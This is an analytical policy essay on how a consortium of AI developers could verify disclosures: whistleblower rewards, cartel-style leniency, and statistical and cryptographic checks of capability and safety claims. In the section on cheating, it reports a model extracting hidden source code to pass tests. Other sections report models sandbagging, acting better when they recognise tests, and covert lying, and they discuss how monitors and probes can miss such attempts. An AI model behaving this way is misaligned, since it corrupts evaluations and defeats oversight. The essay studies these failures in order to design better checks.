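| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Reports of substantial and specific danger or violations of law | No, because the result is harmless |

The engineer could also face a lawsuit for revealing a trade secret. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose one in confidence to a government official or lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But the consortium's inspector is neither, and the member has broken a contract rather than a law.

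The members could fill this gap by contract. Each would promise, in the consortium agreement and in its own employment contracts, that confidentiality duties don't apply to reports made to the inspector. The promise should cover contractors and use SB 53's burden of proof. Employees would need the right to enforce it themselves, because the other members might not spend money defending a rival's former engineer. Anyone who gave the same secrets to a competitor would remain liable, which should make members more willing to sign.

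### Evidence from corporate fraud

Employees have exposed a substantial minority of corporate frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

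Financial rewards seem to have led more employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and such claims are common in health care. Employees revealed 41% of the health-care frauds in the sample and 14% of those in other industries. The comparison isn't an experiment, and the reason may instead be that health-care workers can get evidence of false bills more easily. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a consortium should consider paying for tips.

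These figures cover only detected frauds. The same economists later estimated how much fraud usually stays hidden by using the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors and exposed them to closer scrutiny. They concluded that only about a third of fraud comes to light. A consortium that relied on employees, auditors and the press should probably not expect to detect a larger share of withheld research methods when those methods are short enough to fit on a page.

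Congress created a reward programme at the SEC in 2010. When a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the informant receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. These totals show that large rewards attract useful information, but they don't measure how much fraud the programme deterred.

A consortium could offer a much smaller percentage than the SEC does. Suppose an engineer thinks that reporting carries a 20% chance of losing her job and $3 million in future equity, an average loss of $600,000. A successful tip would also cost her $200,000 by lowering the value of her shares. If half of all tips succeed, she needs a reward of $1.4 million to break even. That is less than 0.1% of a $2 billion penalty, whereas the SEC's lowest rate would pay her $200 million. A reward that large might tempt employees to invent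 evidence, or to wait until the penalty had grown.

### The first member to confess

Members can also report themselves. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised not to criminally prosecute the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation begins, if it meets certain conditions, such as full cooperation. Later confessors don't get this immunity, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

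Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated the effect of leniency from the cartels that the department charged over 20 years. Since nobody can count undiscovered cartels, he built a model in which cartels form, break up and get caught at steady rates. If leniency both exposes existing cartels and deters new ones, discoveries should jump at first and then fall below their old level. Recorded discoveries followed this pattern. The model implied that leniency had raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%.

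These estimates depend heavily on the model. Discoveries might also have fallen because the surviving cartels learned to hide better. Miller studied one policy change in one country, with no comparison group, during a period when cartel penalties were also rising. *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* (Harrington and Chang, 2015) shows that leniency can even increase the number of cartels, for instance if an authority busy with confessions pursues fewer other cases.

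The rule fits a consortium best when two members collude. Suppose members A and B trade training methods with each other and hide them from everyone else. Each gains $500 million. If the consortium finds out, each must pay $2 billion. There is a 10% chance of this if both stay silent. The first to confess must instead hand over the methods and repay only its $500 million. If both decide to confess, each has an even chance of being first.

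| Average result in $ millions (A, B) | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 300, 300 | −1,500, 0 |
| A confesses | 0, −1,500 | −750, −750 |

If A trusts B not to confess, it should stay silent, since $300 million is better than nothing. But if A thinks there is more than about a 29% chance that B will confess, it should confess too. Leniency therefore works here only if it makes the two companies distrust each other, which it might not do if they have a long partnership.

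The consortium could solve this by paying the first confessor a fifth of its partner's penalty. Confessing while B stayed silent would then earn A $400 million, so A should confess whatever it expects B to do. But a member could lure a rival into a scheme and then report it to collect the reward, so the rules would have to exclude whoever started the scheme. Better detection would be safer, because with a high enough chance of being caught, nobody would need a reward to confess. If that chance were 30%, as in the inspection example, colluding in silence would lose each member $100 million on average.

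A member that withholds a method alone has no partner who could report it, though its own staff might. The consortium could charge the member a small late fee if it reports the method within 30 days of the missed deadline, and require it to repay its whole gain if it confesses later but before an inquiry opens. Once an inquiry opens, the member would face the full penalty. Repayment should cover the whole gain because otherwise a member could profit from the method for a year and then confess when an inspector scheduled a visit.

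### Tips from rivals

Paying for tips and protecting informants will also attract bad tips. Of the roughly 25,000 tips that the SEC received in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 came from two people. A consortium would have far fewer informants, but some would work for companies that benefit when a competitor is investigated. An investigation takes up the competitor's researchers' time, and a rival might hope to learn something from the evidence.

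Suppose a member would gain $20 million by falsely accusing a rival and distracting the rival's best team, and the inspector could prove bad faith in a quarter of such cases. The penalty for a knowingly false tip would then have to be at least $80 million, by the same condition as for withholding. The penalty should apply only to deliberate or reckless falsehoods, since honest informants are often wrong about details. The accuser should learn the outcome of the inquiry but see none of the evidence.

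In the EU, companies can complain about suspected breaches of the AI Act by others, but not anonymously, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Only people with a professional connection to the provider can use the anonymous channel. A consortium could likewise require member companies to sign their accusations and let employees withhold their names.

A rival might still pose as an employee, or use someone who recently changed jobs. Researchers often move between AI companies, sometimes amid accusations about what they took with them. When a senior figure left the start-up Thinking Machines for OpenAI, people close to the start-up alleged that he had shared confidential information with competitors, and OpenAI said it didn't share those concerns (Gizmodo). The inspector should therefore ask an anonymous informant for something easy to check, such as a project name and the date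 of a run, and compare it with the member's job list before opening an inquiry. A former employee may know those details too, but if the run took place, the inspector can examine its code without having to trust the informant.

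## Checking a claim about what a model can do

Members of a consortium will report test scores as well as methods, and a false score can look like a true one. If a member reports that its new model scores 80% on a benchmark of programming tasks, the claim is relatively easy to check because somebody else can rerun the test. But the checker has to test the right model, give it the same tools and budget, use tasks it wasn't trained on, and decide how far below 80% the result must fall before it counts against the member.

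### Identifying the model

One product name can cover several versions of a model. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 25% on FrontierMath for a version of o3 that the public couldn't use. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the version released the following April and got about 10%. OpenAI may also have used more compute and a different selection of problems, so both organizations could have reported their results honestly.

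A member can avoid this confusion by depositing a fingerprint of the model's weights when it makes the claim, as it would for a sealed report. The fingerprint should also cover the model's standing instructions, its settings and any filters on its answers, because these can change the score even when the weights stay the same.

The fingerprint is useful only to a checker who has the files, and members will rarely hand them over. More often the checker will send tasks over the internet to a model on the member's machines, and the fingerprint doesn't show which model is answering. Hardware attestation could solve this. A chip with the right security features would calculate the fingerprint of the model it loads and sign the result with a secret key stored in the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that on-chip security features could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any method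 they consider. But the checker would have to trust the chip's supplier, and researchers still can't reliably tell what a program on the chip does if its author has tried to disguise it.

Until that works, the checker can compare outputs. In a short supervised session, the member loads the files with the deposited fingerprint on a neutral machine, and the checker records many answers to each of several hundred prompts. Later the checker sends the same prompts to the model on the member's machines. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers won't be identical, but if the models are the same, each answer should appear about as often. If the deposited model begins its answer to one prompt with "Yes" in 70 of 100 tries and the remote model does so in 50, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1% of comparisons. By combining many prompts, the checker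 can detect much smaller differences.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a test of this kind and found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs measurably different from those of the published weights. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, since companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run. The checker has to keep the test prompts secret and mix them with ordinary requests. Otherwise the member could send the test prompts to the deposited model and everything else to another one.

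### Tools and budget

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that gives the model each task, returns the results of its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. The harness can affect the test result more than the model does.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Testing with the Provider Adapter harness cost less,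 at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The amount of reasoning the tester allows also affects the score. Across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, and at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had already complained, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the benchmark's usual harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in reporting this gain, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later confirmed that the harness makes a large difference to scores.

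Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. Astra's score on the Standard harness was 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

A consortium should require members to state the harness, reasoning effort, spending limit and number of attempts per task with every score. The checker should test the claim using the member's own settings. A second test with a standard harness would allow a fair comparison between members. If a score decides whether safety duties apply, the consortium should use the higher of the two scores, because users will get the member's own tools.

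The rules must also define cheating by the model. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person takes. The model often exploited faults in the test instead of doing the work. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

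| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. If a member had reported any one of the three, a rival could have accused it of being wrong by a factor of more than twenty, with both acting in good faith. The consortium could prevent such disputes by choosing one rule before the test and requiring members to report how many attempts involved cheating.

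### Unseen tasks that work

A model may score well because its training data included the tasks or their solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave this contamination as a reason to abandon a popular benchmark made from real software projects. The company recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

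OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of them broken, while teams of five software engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed.

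These faults make a score of 80% hard to interpret. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are broken. A model could score 80% by passing all 30 broken tasks and 50 of the 70 sound ones, or by passing 10 broken tasks and all 70 sound ones. Its score on the sound tasks could therefore be anything from 71% to 100%. Models can also find the answers instead of working them out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

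The safest approach is for the checker to write new tasks after the member deposits the model's fingerprint. Several engineers should solve each task independently to confirm that the instructions are complete and the tests accept any correct solution. The checker should remove anything from the test environment that reveals the answer.

New tasks may be harder than the old ones, so a lower score isn't necessarily suspicious. The checker can measure the difference in difficulty by running several other models on both sets. If those models score six points lower on average on the new tasks, an honest member should expect a similar drop, such as from 80% to 74%. If the other models score the same on both sets but the member's model drops 15 points, the member's model was probably trained on the old tasks.

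### How many tasks the checker needs

Even a perfectly fair test involves luck. If a model's true success rate is p and the checker gives it n independent tasks, the typical error in the measured score, called the standard error, is

√[p(1 − p)/n].

If the true success rate is 80% and the test has 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so an honest member's model will usually score within about 8 points of 80%. It has about a 1% chance of scoring 70% or lower. A score of 76% is therefore little evidence of a false claim, but a score of 68% would need an explanation.

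Suppose the member's model really scores 75%. To catch the exaggeration, the checker has to set a pass mark that an honest member will rarely miss but this member usually will. If p₀ is the claimed rate and p₁ the true one, the number of tasks needed is about

n = {[1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₀ − p₁)}².

The 1.96 limits the chance of failing an honest member to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching the false claim. With p₀ = 0.80 and p₁ = 0.75, n is roughly 530 tasks and the pass mark is 76.6%. With 100 tasks and a similarly cautious pass mark, the checker would catch the false claim about one time in five.

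| True score of a member that claims 80% | Tasks needed for an 80% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 78% | About 3,200 |
| 75% | About 530 |
| 70% | About 140 |
| 60% | About 36 |

The table applies when success on one task doesn't make success on another more likely. But programming tasks often come in groups from the same project, and a model that does well on one task may do well on the others. If 530 tasks came from 53 projects, ten from each, and the results within a project had a correlation of 0.2, they would give only as much information as about 190 independent tasks. To correct for this, the checker would need tasks from more projects. Repeating the same tasks would reduce the effect of chance on the model's answers, but not on the choice of tasks.

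If ten honest members each make eight claims a year, and the checker tests every claim with a 2.5% chance of wrongly failing it, an average of two true claims will fail each year. Requiring a second failed test on fresh tasks would reduce the chance of wrongly failing a true claim to about 0.06%, but it would also reduce the chance of catching the 75% model from 80% to 64%.

After a failed test, the best next step is usually to ask for the records of the member's original run. If the member claimed 80% and the records show 75%, it reported a figure it could see was untrue. If the records also show 80%, the cause may be luck, contamination or different settings. Running thousands of new tasks to expose a two-point exaggeration is rarely worthwhile when the member's records already show the original score.

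### Reporting the best of many attempts

A member can also benefit from luck by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. LMArena is a website that publicly ranks models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could do this on the site with private versions of their models. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which a developer could use to tune its models to voters' preferences. LMArena disputed parts of the study.

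Suppose a member makes 27 versions of a model, all with a true score of 80%, and tests each on 100 tasks. The highest score will be about 88% on average. If the member reports only that score, a checker who tests the same version on fresh tasks will probably find that it scores around 80%.

The consortium can reduce this problem by requiring members to register each test before running it and report the results of every version. A member can choose the best version using one set of tasks and then measure it on another.

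Some developers also have privileged access to the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's creation and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI didn't disclose this clearly until OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders couldn't check. A developer can also gain from seeing the questions without training on them, for example by choosing the model version or settings that do best on those questions.

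Epoch AI planned to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to a separate set of 50 problems. A set that small can reveal only a large advantage from having seen the other solutions. If a model solved about a quarter of the problems, and its developer had seen the solutions to 250 but not to the other 50, chance could easily explain a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the model's scores on the two groups. A consortium should require members to disclose who paid for a benchmark and who saw it, and should use a larger hidden set.

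### Zero-knowledge proofs

These checks require the member to let somebody test its model, or at least run the model honestly on the checker's tasks. With a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, the member could prove what its model did without revealing the weights.

The member first deposits a fingerprint of the weights, and the checker then sends the tasks. The member runs the model and represents every step of the calculation as equations. Software uses the equations to generate a short proof that weights with that fingerprint produce those answers to those tasks. The checker can verify the proof quickly without repeating the calculation, and a false proof has almost no chance of passing. The member could also use this technique to prove the score, for example that its model got 424 of 530 answers (80%) right.

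The proof doesn't show that the tasks were new or well made, that the member reported all its attempts, or that its customers use the same model. The proof also covers only the calculations inside it, so if the model searches the web during the test, the checker needs separate evidence that the search results were genuine.

The main obstacle is the time a proof takes. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that a single Nvidia A100 chip took just under 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly processed about 2,000 tokens. The chip could do the calculation itself in around half a second, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long. At that speed, proving 530 answers of this length would take five and a half days.

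Frontier models are much larger and may write many thousands of tokens before answering. If the model had 100 times as many weights, each answer were 50 times as long, and computing time rose in proportion, the test would take about 75 years on one chip, or four weeks on 1,000 chips. Researchers have developed faster methods since 2024, so it would probably take less time now. But for a large model, running the test on a neutral machine with an inspector present would still be much cheaper. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for small models, or for a few randomly chosen answers from a longer test.

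### When the claim is a discovery

Developers increasingly announce scientific results to show what their models can do. A checker can't repeat these results on 530 new tasks. Each announcement also usually combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found 3,500, and the company narrowed these to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed an unusual repeating pattern beside the gene for one of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested it might be a new way to edit genes.

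Other scientists can check whether the pattern exists by looking at the DNA. Whether it can edit genes is unknown, because Anthropic hasn't determined what the sequences do and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. The most disputed claim is that Claude made the discovery with only "high-level direction" from Anthropic's scientists. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

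A dated deposit of Mestre's work could show that he found the pattern first, but not whether his work helped Claude find it. To determine that, an inspector would need to check the model's training data and the files the agents could read. A consortium should require both checks before it accepts that a model made a discovery unaided.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, raises similar questions even though a computer has checked its proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in these equations. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. The company said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

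Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. For example, one step of the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function (measures of how it changes) to control the result, while the Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker result. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim the written proof is wrong. But readers can't assume that Lean has checked every step of the written proof. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

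In a simpler example from the same paper, the researchers gave Astra an incorrect proof of a true statement about a polynomial. The proof factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked Astra to write the same argument in Lean, and it produced a correct proof that used the right factors. Anyone who relied on the Lean check alone would have thought the original argument was sound. Similarly, a consortium member's code could work even though the member's written report describes the method wrongly, so the registrar should ask another team to reproduce the result from the report.

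A Lean check also applies only to the exact statement in the code. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended "challenge files" that set out the theorem before anyone supplies a proof, so that the author of the proof can't quietly make the problem easier. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Within a day, two outside organisations confirmed that both the statement and the proof were correct (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

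OpenAI's theorem satisfies the official wording of the Navier–Stokes problem, but many mathematicians wanted an answer to a different question. The proof relies on a carefully designed outside force pushing the fluid, which the wording allows. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians have since shown that OpenAI's method can't work without that force. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it won't consider a prize until a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, claimed a proof without any outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they hadn't released the data needed to check a key step, so by late November nobody outside their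 team had verified the proof.

Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI's system had benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On 8 September, OpenAI said that nobody at the company had seen their work before its release, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training". Outsiders would need the training records to check this.

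The proof also does not show how well the model would do alone. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once, and OpenAI's staff passed useful ideas between groups and switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the work. A report to a consortium should include these details, because rivals need to know whether the result came from a better model or a larger budget.

Other claims remain almost impossible to assess. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. A consortium could record such a result as unconfirmed, but it shouldn't credit or pay the member until independent experts have checked the proof.

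### Why understating is harder to expose

A member can understate its model's ability more easily than overstate it, because understating only requires the model to do badly, while overstating requires a performance that the model can't repeat. One successful run under fair conditions shows that the model can do a task, but a failed run may mean only that the tester used the wrong settings.

A checker can easily underestimate a model by accident. Someone who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games would have greatly underestimated what it could do with better access to its earlier reasoning. Lack of time causes similar errors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to spend five business days on Astra and received four. Evaluators often need at least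 20, according to a voluntary standard for their work.

Repeated failures are weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than they seem. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts. A company that can run 10,000 agents at once might therefore rely on an ability that a careful tester never saw.

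This calculation also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A developer can make a model underperform on purpose, and a model might do so on its own if it recognises a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Suppose a model can solve 90% of the tasks but deliberately fails one in nine of those. The checker will measure about 80%, and adding more tasks will narrow the margin of error without correcting the result.

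The checker can make it harder for a member to understate a model's ability by choosing the harness and budget, allowing many attempts and using the best credible result. With access to the weights, the checker can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If the copy's score rises much more than so little training normally achieves, the model probably had the ability already. The checker can also compare the test result with the score expected from the member's declared compute, and with the work the member's staff give the model. If engineers rely on the model every day for tasks it fails in the official test, the test result is probably wrong.

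The member's internal records may provide stronger evidence. A company that deliberately reports 80% for a model that can score 90% has probably measured the higher figure somewhere. The consortium should require an officer to certify that the company knows of no higher result under any settings, and to list every test the company ran. An inspector could then prove the claim false by finding a single internal score of 90%, without having to get the model to perform at its best.

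This won't work if the developer doesn't know its model is underperforming, because its records would then agree with its report. Its only duty would be to correct the error once it found out.

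## Checking a claim that a model is safe

A checker can test a benchmark score by rerunning the benchmark. A safety claim is harder to check because it concerns what a model won't do, mostly in situations that haven't arisen yet. The failures that matter most are rare, and ordinary testing may never produce one. A company can also make a risky model safer by limiting what it can access, monitoring what it does and responding quickly to alarms. The safety claim usually depends on these safeguards too, so a checker who tests only the model will miss part of it.

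A member might report, "When our staff use this model, it tries to get around its controls in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks." The checker needs to know what counts as trying, which tasks the figure covers and how the member would notice an attempt. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims, for example that the test tasks are a fair substitute for real ones. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers couldn't yet justify many of these assumptions. If a consortium required its members to do the same for every safety claim, the checker could start with the weakest assumption.

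### How many clean trials the claim needs

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The checker wants the largest p that could still plausibly produce a clean record. Setting the chance of a clean record at 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean trials, the checker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of "under 1 in 100,000", the checker needs about 300,000 trials without a single failure.

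An honest member can easily fail this test, because even a model ten times safer than claimed would fail at least once in about 26% of such tests. A single failure therefore doesn't refute the claim, but to accept it the checker would then need about 474,000 trials in total with no second failure.

Running the trials may be feasible. If each takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the model could finish 300,000 in 50 hours. Reading the results at five minutes each would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work, so the checker would have to use another AI model to read them. If that model missed half of the failures, the checker would need 600,000 trials with no failure found, instead of 300,000.

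The trials must also resemble real use and, like benchmark tasks, be independent. If a checker ran 300 scenarios 1,000 times each, the model could still misbehave in up to 1% of situations. Real users will create situations that no tester thought of.

### When the model recognises the test

More trials won't help if the model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a project with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers trained models to avoid covert actions such as lying, withholding information or deliberately doing badly in a test. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

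But the models often reasoned that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed this reasoning and rarer when they added more. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests, and might disappear in ordinary use.

A large test can be almost worthless if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of the 300,000 trials can reveal a failure. A clean record then shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The checker may not be able to tell which trials those 3,000 are. OpenAI found that some models reasoned about tests so elaborately that its researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

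Records of a model's real work can help check whether it is safe, because the model is less likely to treat an engineer's ordinary task as a test. A checker needs access inside the company to see those records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. The paper calls for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with the same access as employees.

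### What behaviour can't show

Seth and Sankarapu argue in a May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, that even unlimited testing couldn't support the most important safety claims, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during every test produces the same results as a model that never had one, so running more tests can't distinguish them.

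They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also describe an "audit gap" between the access needed to check the evidence a law relies on and the access independent checkers can get. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and found the gap in all seven cases they examined most closely. California's SB 53 was among the worst because, in their view, checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require independent checkers to have access to the inside of models, which they don't have. The comparison used the voluntary access agreements of 2024 and 2025 and left out one-off arrangements, so the newest agreements may have narrowed the gap.

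Seth and Sankarapu want developers to give checkers evidence from inside the model. One kind comes from a linear probe, a simple statistical test for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Checkers could also alter part of the internal activity to see how the model's behaviour changes, or compare the model before and after training.

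When failures are rare, most of a probe's alarms will be false, as with the signs of withheld results. If a model tries to get around its controls in 10 of 1,000,000 tasks, a probe with those error rates would flag about 10,000 harmless tasks, so about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Researchers also develop probes using known kinds of deception, and a new kind might look different. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for reading a model's internal activity aren't yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

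A better reply to their argument is that a developer can claim that its controls would catch a misbehaving model, rather than that the model has no hidden objectives. A checker can test this claim by playing the part of a hostile model. Suppose 3,000 clean trials show that the model tries to misbehave in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the monitors catch all 300 attempts that the checker plants. The monitors then probably miss fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. Together, these results suggest that unnoticed attempts occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. Reaching this estimate takes 3,300 trials instead of 300,000.

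The calculation assumes that the model's own attempts are no harder to catch than the planted ones. That assumption would fail if the model misbehaved only where monitoring was weak, and the first figure would be unreliable if the model recognised the tests. Seth and Sankarapu would also object that such controls only compensate for a flaw that nobody has located. That is true, but a consortium that wants to keep a risk below a stated level can accept such controls if they work. Seth and Sankarapu themselves consider behavioural testing adequate for many narrower claims, such as whether a model has a certain ability. A consortium should therefore refuse claims such as "the model has no hidden goals" and ask members for claims about their controls.

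### Four levels of assurance

A panel also needs to know how much confidence to place in a check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. Auditors would interview staff and see non-public material such as model internals, training processes, compute allocation and governance records. At higher levels, they would see more and take less on trust.

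| Level | What the auditor can assess | Access and reliance on the company | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
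| AAL-3 | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Whether the company has deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Enough to rule out such deception | Not yet feasible |

A treaty between hostile states would need something like AAL-4, the highest level, because each side would expect the other to cheat. A consortium of competitors has a milder version of the same problem. If it suspects falsification, it needs to know whether a member has deceived its auditor, and only AAL-4 can rule that out.

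Audits at the lower levels can still prove a breach, because an internal test that contradicts the member's report is enough even if the auditor saw only part of the company's records. A clean audit is weaker evidence, since a determined member could have hidden damaging records from the auditor. The consortium should publish the audit level with every result so that nobody mistakes a clean AAL-1 audit for proof of honesty.

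Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. For example, a member might give a model access to its payroll system a week after an audit found the model safe without that access. The old finding would be little evidence that the model is safe with it, so the member should have to report the change and the auditor should reassess the model.

### What developers have let outsiders see

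In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. The companies used the same online interfaces as outside software developers, and each relaxed some safety filters for the other. Anthropic's team didn't use tests that required access to the models' private reasoning. To avoid major misunderstandings, the companies exchanged results before each published its own findings.

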